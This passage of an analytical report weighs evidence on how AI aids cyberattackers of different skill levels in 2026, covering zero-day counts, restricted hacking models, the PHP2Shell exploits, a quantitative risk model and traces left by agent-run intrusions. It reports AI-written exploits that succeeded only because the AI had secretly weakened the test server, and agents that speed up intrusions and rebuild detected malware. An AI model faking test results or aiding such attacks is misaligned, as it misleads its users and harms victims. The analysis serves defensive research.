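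These criminals were already skilled. Google said the group behind the exploit had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", according to The Next Web. That places it at OC3, where RAND's experts already saw a 60 to 80 per cent chance of finding and using a zero-day, so AI probably saved the group time or money more than it gave it a new ability. Even with AI, the exploit had implementation errors that probably hindered its use, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The flaw also required a valid username and password, so criminals with a stock of stolen logins could have used it widely, but a newcomer would have had to buy some first.

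The lone activist who used an undocumented WordPress flaw that spring remains the most likely example of AI giving an unskilled attacker a real gain, but that person's background is unknown. Among elite attackers, Google saw groups linked to China and North Korea put a lot of effort into AI-assisted research on flaws. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. But these flaws were already known, and Google did not report that any state group had used AI to find a zero-day and then attacked someone with it.

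### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest evidence about what AI can add to expert skill comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the think tank IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited it to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. The think tank CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and had combined several flaws into a single attack.

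Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Two months later, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and assessed the two skills separately.

The review found a clear jump in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The trend would have reached the model's score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

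The two models had looked nearly equal in some earlier comparisons because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners, and because several tests were too easy to show a difference. Harder tests showed a clear gap. Mythos Preview also did better than Claude Opus 4.8 in one of Irregular's sets of simulated attacks, completing 29.2 per cent of runs compared with 16.6 per cent.

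Many of the tests in the index describe a flaw to the model and ask it to write the exploit, so they are weak evidence of how well it finds flaws. To study discovery, Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May.

Spending rose at the same time, which weakens this evidence. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. If an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000 of use, a company that raises its budget from $10,000 to $50,000 will find 50 flaws instead of 10 without a better model. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new models on the same budget, so Epoch AI called the practical gain in discovery unclear.

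The partners' reports point in different directions:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but said it found no new types of flaw.
- The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of authorised hacking tests in under three weeks.
- The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms. They had already used other AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was finding issues at a more advanced level.

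A startup called AISLE also said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this is limited evidence that small models could find such flaws themselves. But together with the curl result, it suggests that models were already good at finding flaws before April.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were a lower rate of false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Part of the reason is that the model is good at exploiting flaws, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This could help unskilled attackers a lot, because beginners lose the most time to invented findings and need less expertise when the model checks its own work.

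For now, few unskilled attackers can use such a model freely. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is modestly stronger on hacking tests, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Since then, the public has had a version with limits on hacking, while selected organisations have had fuller access.

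Restricting the best model gave some defenders a head start, and others made similar progress with their own tools. With help from internal AI tools, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in the two versions of its Chrome browser released in June, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). Once a vendor has fixed a flaw, no attacker can use it as a zero-day. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicted that AI would eventually make software harder to exploit than ever, but warned of a dangerous period before then.

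### Google's counts of exploited zero-days

If AI has made zero-days easier to get, attackers should be using more of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports its figures, and the table adds monthly rates for the other rows. The row for flaws that already had a fix or were public comes from subtraction, so it is approximate.

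| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already public, per month | About 2.6 | About 6.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 |

By this calculation, a little over half of the increase came from flaws that were already public. Google drew the same conclusion, attributing the rise to rapid attacks with high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, *Google*). It suggested that attackers might find it easier to have AI study a published fix than to discover a new flaw.

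In November, Google reported 22 exploited zero-days for August. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, compares this with 11 per month earlier in the year. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance about once in 440 months. The true chance is higher, because one campaign can use several flaws and one investigation can uncover them all.

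The baseline average of 11 a month is also uncertain, because the September study ran through August and may already include that month. If it included all 22 of August's cases, the other seven months averaged only about 9.4, and August alone accounts for more than half of the rise over 2025. But Google may have learned of some of those cases after it finished the study. Data from later months would show whether August began a lasting increase or was an exception.

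Even a lasting rise would have several possible causes. Attackers who already used zero-days may be finding more of them with AI, which would make elite attackers more capable or at least more productive. New groups like GTG-10007 may have started to find their own, which would mean the ability is spreading to less skilled attackers. Defenders may also be noticing more, since a zero-day enters the count only when someone catches an attacker using it. If attackers used 40 a month throughout, and defenders noticed 20 per cent of them one year and 55 per cent the next, the monthly count would rise from 8 to 22 with no change in the attackers.

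AI probably improves detection, since it can help analysts read more logs and reconstruct how an intruder got in. Finding more flaws also helps, because defenders who learn of a flaw can look back for earlier attempts to use it. Larger campaigns give defenders more chances to notice a zero-day in use, which would by itself raise the count of those detected. Some attackers may also be using up their stocks faster because they fear that a defender's AI will find the same flaws and make them useless.

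The overall number of disclosed flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which shows that finding flaws has become easier for some people. Most of the finders were probably researchers and vendors, and attackers used only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The flaws that Google could link to AI were more serious than the rest. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google thinks this largely reflects where researchers point their agents, and notes that public records miss many AI-found flaws.

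A defender's discovery can also help attackers if customers are slow to install the fix, because attackers can exploit the disclosed flaw without having to find one themselves. In February 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote access software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

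The counts do not show which attackers used the flaws. A rising total would support the view that AI spreads the ability if a growing share of zero-days were used by groups that had never used one before. Without those shares, the counts are consistent with almost any answer about who gains most.

### Two PHP flaws and hundreds of broken exploits

In October 2026, people with very different levels of skill, many of them using AI, tried to exploit the same two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers named the flaws PHP2Shell.

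A 2024 security audit had found one of the flaws. Work on a fix stalled because the PHP team knew of no way for an attacker to take over a machine with the flaw and every possible fix had drawbacks, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that the flaws were serious. Calif's team had used AI to help develop working exploits, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

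AI helped Calif with the harder of the two skills. The mistake had been known for two years, but a way to use it had been missing. That is a gain for experts, and the agreement among several teams suggests that equally skilled attackers could have done the same.

According to Otto, Google saw hundreds of purported exploits within days of the fix's release on 21 October, most of them broken and probably written by AI. Elias Taylor, a software developer, put the number on GitHub in the thousands ten hours after the announcement. Taylor writes in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (2026) that none worked on an ordinary PHP server.

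Taylor describes exploits that apparently succeeded only because the AI had first added another severe weakness to the test server. The people who published them had seen the attacks succeed on screen. An expert would have noticed the added weakness, but somebody who relies on the model to check its own work has no way to tell. The same problem could cancel the benefit a beginner gets from a model that tests its findings, unless the model reports the test accurately.

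Real servers also had a defence that the public exploits could not beat, which places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory so that an attacker cannot know where to aim. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quotes Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck, who called many of the exploits he saw "garbage and nonfunctional". McIntyre's own team found a way past the defence, but said this was far from trivial. Operators of botnets, networks of hijacked machines, tried the public exploits on a large scale, and experts told Greig that none of the attempts had worked by 23 October.

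A few attackers probably did better. Amazon saw attempts from 17 October, four days before the fix and about two days before rumours spread on social media. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws, which Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel called "by far the highest quality confirmation" so far (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). However, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. The early attempts also cast some doubt on OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). As far as anyone knows, the statement is true of the flaws Calif reported in August, but attackers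 were trying to exploit them soon afterwards.

The episode is the clearest sign that skill still mattered a great deal in late 2026. Hundreds of people with AI assistants produced almost nothing that worked, while a few specialist teams succeeded. The comparison is unfair, however, because Calif and the other specialist teams had worked on the flaws for weeks or months, and the crowd had a few days. Commercial models may also have refused to help strangers with an obvious attack, or helped them badly. The flaws were unusually difficult, and simpler ones are easier to exploit. Google's November report describes an automated system, exploit_agent, that attacks newly patched flaws without human direction.

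Beginners also don't need to build an exploit if someone else publishes a working one. On 22 October, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed one. Hutchins told Greig that several attackers probably had lists of vulnerable servers ready. The security research group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix, so attackers with a working exploit could still have plenty of targets long after specialists have moved on.

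## A risk model that estimates the gain for each tier

Each kind of evidence so far covers only part of the range of attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) covered all five of RAND's OC levels with one method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but they had to estimate the gain from AI instead of measuring it. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the project. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts the paper among the few publications that researchers in this field build on.

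The team modelled nine scenarios, each with its own attacker level, type of victim and method of attack. The expected harm per year in a scenario is the product of four numbers:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers split each attack into the ATT&CK tactics it needs and estimated the chance of completing each one, given that the earlier ones had worked. An attack fails if any tactic fails, so they multiplied these chances to get the overall chance of success.

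They first estimated these numbers for a world without useful AI, mostly from data that predate attackers' widespread use of it. They then asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular test problems. The problems came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. "Current" AI matched the best results in late 2025, 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. "Saturated" AI was a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task in both.

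Nine human experts took eight weeks to estimate one scenario, at a cost of $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. They then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's range to produce a range for the total harm.

### Ransomware against small firms

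In the scenario the human experts estimated, a ten-person crew rents ransomware from a larger group. The crew breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in an internet-facing system, then steals and encrypts their data. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 partners of ransomware groups and assumed that 200 were crews of this size. They estimated that about 10 of those crews attack such firms, get in through software flaws, and both steal and encrypt data.

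The simulated experts estimated the same scenario, and the AI columns below show their most likely values.

| | Without AI | Current AI (late 2025) | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per crew per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
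| Chance of lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Four more steps, such as finding the valuable data and sending it out, already had an 85 or 90 per cent chance of success without AI, so the researchers did not ask how AI would change them. Multiplying the chances for all nine steps without AI gives an overall chance of 6.4 per cent. At that rate, ten crews making 200 attempts each a year would succeed 128 times. Each success costs the victim about $815,000. This includes an average ransom of $165,000, which counts the victims who pay nothing, since only about 30 per cent pay. The researchers round the cost to $0.8 million, which gives total losses of $102 million a year.

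The same multiplication gives a success rate of about 10 per cent with current AI and 13 per cent with saturated AI. Successful attacks would rise from 128 a year to about 270 with current AI and almost 590 with saturated AI. No single number in the table doubles, but the small gains compound. With saturated AI, about half of the increase comes from more attempts and half from a higher success rate.

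This shortcut is only a rough guide, because multiplying the most likely values does not give the most likely total. In the paper's random sampling, the 5th to 95th percentile range is $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with current AI and $30 million to $2.9 billion with saturated AI.

The human experts expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed about who within the tier would gain. Some thought AI would help the weaker crews and do little for the strong ones. Others pointed out that the weaker crews may carry out few attacks, since the top eight sellers of network access account for 80 per cent of listings. Another argument was that hacking skill is not the hardest barrier to entry. LockBit asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, and a crew needs a known name to make its threats credible.

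### The results by attacker level

| Level | Scenarios | Estimated effect of current AI on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Deceptive emails that divert invoice payments | Largest proportional rise of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords; theft of logins for sale | Rises in both; the data thieves attack more often but succeed no more often |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Rises in the first two, falls for large firms |
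| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller and a larger power company | Rises in both, though the simulated experts saw little help yet with sophisticated exploits |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Falls |

Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an attacker's level and the gain from AI, although the largest gain at the bottom and the loss at the top seem to support the view that AI helps unskilled attackers most. The design could hardly have revealed such a relationship, because only one scenario is at OC1 and one at OC5, and the nine scenarios differ in victim and method as well as in attacker. The simulated experts attributed the phishing result to AI's ability to write personal emails and research the recipients, which would also help a skilled crew sending the same emails.

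The fall at the top is probably not real. Part of it comes from the simulated experts' argument that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, though they also said an elite team could limit the problem. The rest comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million, but one in ten costs $50 million. The average is $5.9 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare $50 million attack lowers the average to $1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more even ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average in the same way. GTG-1002, which saved most of the labour on its attacks even though Claude invented findings, is better evidence about capable state teams.

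The results are also multiples of each scenario's own baseline, so the attackers with the largest multiple may not add the most harm, as in the invented example of novices and elite crews. Adding up the nine scenarios would not give the world's total, because each covers a narrow kind of attack.

More fundamentally, the model can describe beginners doing more of what they already do, but not attacks that were previously out of their reach, which are what most concern people worried about AI helping unskilled attackers. Murray and colleagues left out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. They give the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Nobody assumes that this happens now, so the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any gain still gives zero.

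The paired scenarios come closest to testing whether AI lets attackers move up to harder targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of crews attacking small firms rises, while the number attacking large ones barely changes. This suggests that criminal crews would use AI to attack more small firms rather than better-defended ones. In the power company pair, more attackers target the larger company as AI improves, but successful attacks rise less against it than against the smaller one.

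### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why cheaper attacks would hurt small and badly run organisations most. These organisations, which they call "trailing-edge", depend on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had trained any staff in security during the previous year.

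Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble for companies while the shortage of expert attackers that Irregular described protected them, but cheaper attack labour makes the gamble worse. Murphy and Stone attribute part of the shortage to the risk of arrest and to well-paid software jobs, which drew skilled people away from crime. Companies that neglected security also rarely paid for the harm to customers whose data they lost.

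Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit if spending is low and defenders benefit if it is high, because a defender who keeps looking can eventually find every flaw in a fixed system. Murphy and Stone qualify this result, arguing that many companies will not keep looking and tend to raise their spending only after an attack. AI could therefore make Google's software safer while making a regional wholesaler easier to rob. Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to develop exploits sooner, so copying the best defenders of 2025 would not be enough.

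A small increase in risk per company can add up to a large total loss. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a successful ransomware attack by one percentage point at 100,000 firms of the size in Murray's scenario. That would mean 1,000 more successful attacks a year, which at $815,000 each would cost $815 million. This is more than three times the $250 million added by the ten elite crews in the invented example, though hardly any of the firms would notice the change in their own risk.

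At a success rate of 6.4 per cent, 1,000 more successful attacks take about 15,600 more attempts, or about 7,800 if AI also doubles the success rate. The ten crews in the baseline make 2,000 attempts, and the simulated experts' most likely values imply only about 2,400 more even with saturated AI. Murphy and Stone's surge therefore needs a much larger rise in attempts than the simulated experts predicted.

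The disagreement is mostly about how many attacks one crew will run. The simulated experts thought that more attacks would expose a crew to the police and require more servers and supervision. Some human experts expected AI to remove the most time-consuming technical work, while others doubted that crews would want the extra risk.

The 2026 campaigns support Murphy and Stone on this point. The simulated experts' range went up to 588 attempts a year for a crew using current AI, while the FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in under six weeks. The comparison is loose, since getting into a firewall is only an early step towards collecting a ransom, but it suggests that labour limits the early stages less than it did. The attacker also abandoned well-protected networks for easier ones, as Murphy and Stone would expect.

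Murphy and Stone's argument is about victims and does not settle which attackers make the money. Neglected firms take less skill to break into, so beginners with agents could get into many of them, though established crews are still better placed to turn access into money. Murphy and Stone may also underrate how much such firms benefit when their suppliers improve security. A firm that keeps its email and files with a large cloud company gets some of that company's security without doing anything.

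### Testing the estimates against newer evidence

Murray and colleagues made their estimates before the agents of 2026 existed, and one of their two benchmarks, Cybench, has already become too easy. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, left it out of a similar model in July because the best models solved about 93 per cent of it. Murray and colleagues' "saturated" column is therefore probably a better guide to late 2026 than their "current" one. Even the "saturated" estimates may be too low, since experts had to guess what an AI that solves isolated puzzles could do in a long attack. The benchmark tasks were also sometimes a poor match for what they were used to estimate. For example, the researchers estimated the size of ransoms from Cybench's cryptography tasks because they had nothing better.

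Another weakness is that the results for eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts. All five were the same model under different descriptions, and their answers varied less than those of the human experts. If their estimates were all too low by the same proportion, the ranking of the scenarios would not change, but the error was uneven in the one scenario that both groups estimated. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The case for a rising floor depends largely on the number of attackers, so the risk model probably understates it.

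SaferAI says it has not yet checked its models against real incidents, and accepts that the models treat defences as fixed and the four numbers as independent. A commenter on its post objected that attacks should multiply once they become profitable, and that defenders should spend more once their losses mount. The commenter would rather ask experts to estimate the total harm directly. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from, but agreed that the static design is probably the biggest drawback for now. The objection matters particularly for neglected firms, because AI would turn them from unprofitable targets into profitable ones.

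The data on harm are thin as well. Murray and colleagues thought their ransomware scenario could involve anywhere from 1 to 40 crews. Estimates of total global harm are no more certain. Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that central estimate.

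Anterola and colleagues use newer inputs, including AISI's results on The Last Ones, and their central figures imply that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. But they chose illustrative values for the success rates, attack volumes and other settings. They also assumed that AI raises the success rate for only the lower three of their five attacker tiers, so their model can be used to estimate the harm that follows from that assumption but not to test it.

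Neither model accounts well for rare disasters. GovAI's July 2026 study *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* found that the main obstacle to creating self-spreading programs like NotPetya is writing an "elite exploit", one that takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write such an exploit, the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. The middle tier would gain a skill that only the best teams have had. None of Murray's nine scenarios involves a worm, so their results leave out such losses at every attacker level.

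## Whether automated intrusions still give attackers away

Investigators have usually identified attackers through mistakes, such as a reused email address or a misspelled word, or through a colleague with a grudge. The 2026 cases suggest that agents remove a few of these mistakes, leave others and add some of their own. Agents also make attackers faster, so defenders can notice an intrusion and still be too late to stop it.

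| Mistake | Effect of agents | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reused infrastructure | Partly remove it | GTG-20006's agents set up disposable servers, but GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies from servers it had used before |
| Personal accounts | Leave it | One operator's public GitHub activity gave away a home city |
| Working hours and language | Partly remove it | Scheduled jobs run at any hour, but exploit_agent contained Russian comments |
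| Typing errors and noisy actions | Replace it | Agents make fewer typing errors but issue far more commands |
| Reused code | Replace it | Many unrelated groups now run the same public frameworks |
| Exposed servers | Leave it, with new causes | An agent published its own operator's files |
| Leaks by insiders | Partly remove it | Small crews have fewer people who might leak, but agents keep detailed logs |
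| Errors in cashing out | Probably make it less useful to investigators | GTG-50020's bots opened verified exchange accounts in bulk |

Automation protects attackers most by reducing the number of people who could leak. If each member of a crew has a 1 per cent chance of leaking its files in any year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 56 per cent for the 81 people on Mango's budget at Conti, but 5 per cent for five people working with agents.

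Attackers may also have become harder to trace when they cash out. GTG-50020 got bots through the kind of identity checks that made Conti's salaries traceable, and tricked people into completing genuine checks for it. An investigator who follows money to an account verified this way may find a victim's name instead of the attacker's.

### Servers and tokens left in the open

The French-speaking GTG-50014 operator who collected other people's exposed logins was just as careless. Anthropic lists the exposed address of one of the operator's servers, several Telegram bot tokens, a relay server with its login written into the code, and at least one upload to a public text-sharing site from inside a victim's network.

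Each of these is useful to an investigator. A server address leads to a hosting company, which has a customer on file, and anyone who holds a bot's token can control the bot. The operator also sold stolen payment cards from a website whose address imitated that of the French national police. Anthropic thinks the imitation was branding for the shop. Criminals who sell to the public need a name that customers will recognise, and investigators can follow that name even if agents carry out the intrusions.

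Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator or an agent made these mistakes. In a case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the agent made the mistake. A Chinese-speaking operator was sending commands over Telegram to an agent running on the DeepSeek model. In response to one command, the agent started a file server, which lets other machines download files, in the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. This exposed the operator's API keys, attack scripts, target lists and command history, along with logs of the agent's own sessions.

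The operator had been careful in other ways, such as emptying attack folders after use. Unit 42 concluded that agents create new risks for attackers because they leave evidence that manual work would not. That is true of the session logs, which record what the agent tried and why it gave up on particular targets. Leaving a server open is an older problem, as LockBit's leaked database showed.

The operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 confirmed data theft from three organisations and control of 11 other systems. The agent's own attacks failed, and all the confirmed compromises came from the operator's manual work.

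The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three more exposed servers, which the security company TrendAI studied. On one of them, attackers had used CyberStrikeAI, a free security-testing tool, to divide the work among 44 agents. The tool had written a report on each of at least 19 organisations, all in the same format and with an index of the evidence, which left a detailed record of what the attackers had done. The other two servers belonged to people who used AI mainly as an assistant. One was an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and still left the server exposed.

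The DeepSeek operator's case and the attacks on Japan came to light through exposed servers, so they can't show how often attackers leave servers exposed. But they show how much such a server now contains. An agent platform keeps the instructions, targets and results in one place, whereas Conti's secrets were spread across the chats of dozens of people and came out only because an insider released them.

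### exploit_agent, which ran without a person

An attack that runs without a human operator should leave the fewest human traces. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it had found in which AI handled every step from discovering a flaw to breaking in. The system, which Google named exploit_agent, monitors popular web software for security updates and compares the code before and after each one. It infers from the difference which flaw the vendor has fixed, writes an exploit and uses it against sites that have not yet updated.

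Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that Google found the system on a staging server its owner had left exposed. Attackers use staging servers to keep tools and stolen data. Data on this one pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and planting webshells, small programs that let an attacker send commands to a web server. One script deleted webshells that rival attackers had left, which also destroys evidence of who else had been there.

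The system was easy to notice. Otto reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. Identifying who ran the system is much harder. Google's evidence is a set of Russian comments in the code, including an instruction in a settings file to enter API keys there and not in a chat. A coding assistant seems to have written that instruction for its user. If so, the comments still hold a clue about the operator, because they probably show which language the operator used with the model.

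The Russian-language comments are still a weak clue. A model can write comments in any language, and the attackers behind Olympic Destroyer planted far more elaborate evidence. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) adds that the comments came from one installation on one server, so a Russian speaker may have built the system, operated it or both. Google did not name a group or a state.

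Google's description also covers only the attacks. Somebody still had to obtain or build the system, rent a server and supply the API keys, and probably chose to aim it at French sites. The owner had several chances to make a mistake in those steps, and made at least one by leaving the server exposed.

### What agents write while they work

exploit_agent is one system, but a larger set of intrusions shows similar traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, studied campaigns for Unit 42 in which attackers used agents across several kinds of system. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, gives the main figures. There were more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, the attacker planted a webshell through a weakness in a web application and then handed over to an agent.

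The clearest trace was timing. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was typing and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. In one intrusion, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. If this agent's typical gap was also close to 1.4 seconds, it worked in quick bursts with pauses between them. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

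Commands that arrive faster than anyone can type, yet change in response to errors, are a good sign of an agent. Ordinary scripts are also fast, but they follow a fixed sequence, whereas these agents reacted to what happened. One tried five ways of gaining administrator rights in turn, and built its own attack program on the victim's machine when ready-made ones failed.

In every campaign, the agents also divided their commands into sections with headings and added long explanatory comments. In more than half, the scripts contained notes on what the agent was doing and why. Investigators usually have to infer an intruder's purpose from the commands, but they could read it in these notes.

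This helps with detection much more than attribution, because two unrelated attackers who use the same model will get similar headings and notes. The agents also wrote new code for each job. Faisal notes that this leaves no stable fingerprint linking an attack to a particular group, unlike the shared code that helped the FBI link the Sony attack to WannaCry.

Unit 42 may have found these campaigns because their agents were so conspicuous, in which case its study misses quieter ones. Agents are not always noisy, and the DeepSeek agent that exposed its operator contacted only about 40 of the more than 25,000 potentially vulnerable Chinese systems on its list. Agents' writing habits may also change with each new generation of models. Speed is probably a more lasting trace, because it is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

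### The chance of being noticed, and the time left to act

Agents can make each action less conspicuous and still be noticed about as often, because they can also take many more actions. Suppose a human intruder takes 30 actions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the defenders. The chance that all 30 go unnoticed is 0.95^30, or 21.5 per cent, so the defenders notice the intruder 78.5 per cent of the time. An agent that halves the risk of each action but takes twice as many is noticed 78.1 per cent of the time.

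Real agents may take far more than double the number of actions. An intruder taking 800 actions would need a detection risk of about 0.19 per cent per action, one twenty-sixth of the human's, to keep the overall chance of being noticed at 78.5 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a single action in the example might take several commands. The chances of detection are also not independent. A security product that misses an action once will probably miss it again, so repetition adds less risk than the formula implies. But a burst of hundreds of commands may set off an alert that no single command would.

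*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article by the security-testing company TrustedSec, argues that these frameworks get in through persistence and the number of attempts they make, without new exploits. A tool that works this way will usually give defenders plenty to notice, so the outcome depends on how soon they react.

In the next table, the human spreads the 30 actions evenly over five days and the agents spread 60 over ten hours. An alert counts as "in time" only if the defenders can read it and respond before the last action, when the attack ends. The third row shows an agent that does not improve stealth, which is perhaps what a beginner who cannot judge an agent's behaviour would get.

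| Intruder | Noticed at all | Noticed in time, eight-hour response | Noticed in time, one-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 30 actions at 5% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Quieter agent, 60 actions at 2.5% | 78.1% | 26.2% | 74.5% |
| Clumsy agent, 60 actions at 5% | 95.4% | 46.0% | 93.7% |

If defenders take eight hours to respond, only alerts from the agent's first two hours are useful. The clumsy agent is almost certain to be noticed, but it is still more likely than not to finish its theft. Speed therefore makes up for a lack of stealth against a slow defender, and a beginner can get that speed by using an agent. Most of this advantage disappears against a team that responds within an hour, and stealth matters again.

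Recent intrusions are short enough for this to be a problem. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes an intrusion in which the attacker used more than 50 techniques, few of them novel. Unit 42 saw signs of AI, such as several agents working in parallel and structured files used to carry information between sessions. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used leading models, though extortionists have reason to exaggerate.

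Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* covers more than 750 incidents in 50 countries. It reports that the time attackers took to get data out fell from five hours to about 72 minutes, and that AI may have contributed. A company that takes eight hours to respond would be too late in either case. In a briefing reported by CyberScoop, Unit 42 warned that organisations are "ill-equipped to detect and to respond quickly" to attacks this fast.

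An alert that arrives too late to prevent harm can still help a company work out which passwords to change and which customers to warn, and it preserves evidence that could help identify the attacker. Late alerts help victims of espionage more than victims of a quick theft, because spies usually want to stay in the network. GTG-20006's agents could rebuild malware that security products had detected, but a victim that learned of the intrusion could still close off the group's access.

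### Frameworks that anyone can download

The biggest change for attribution may be in the tools attackers use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with help from Mandiant, is a guide for companies facing attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. It treats these highly automated intrusions as a new kind of threat. ARTEX was designed for security testers, so attackers who use it leave much the same traces as one another and as legitimate testers.

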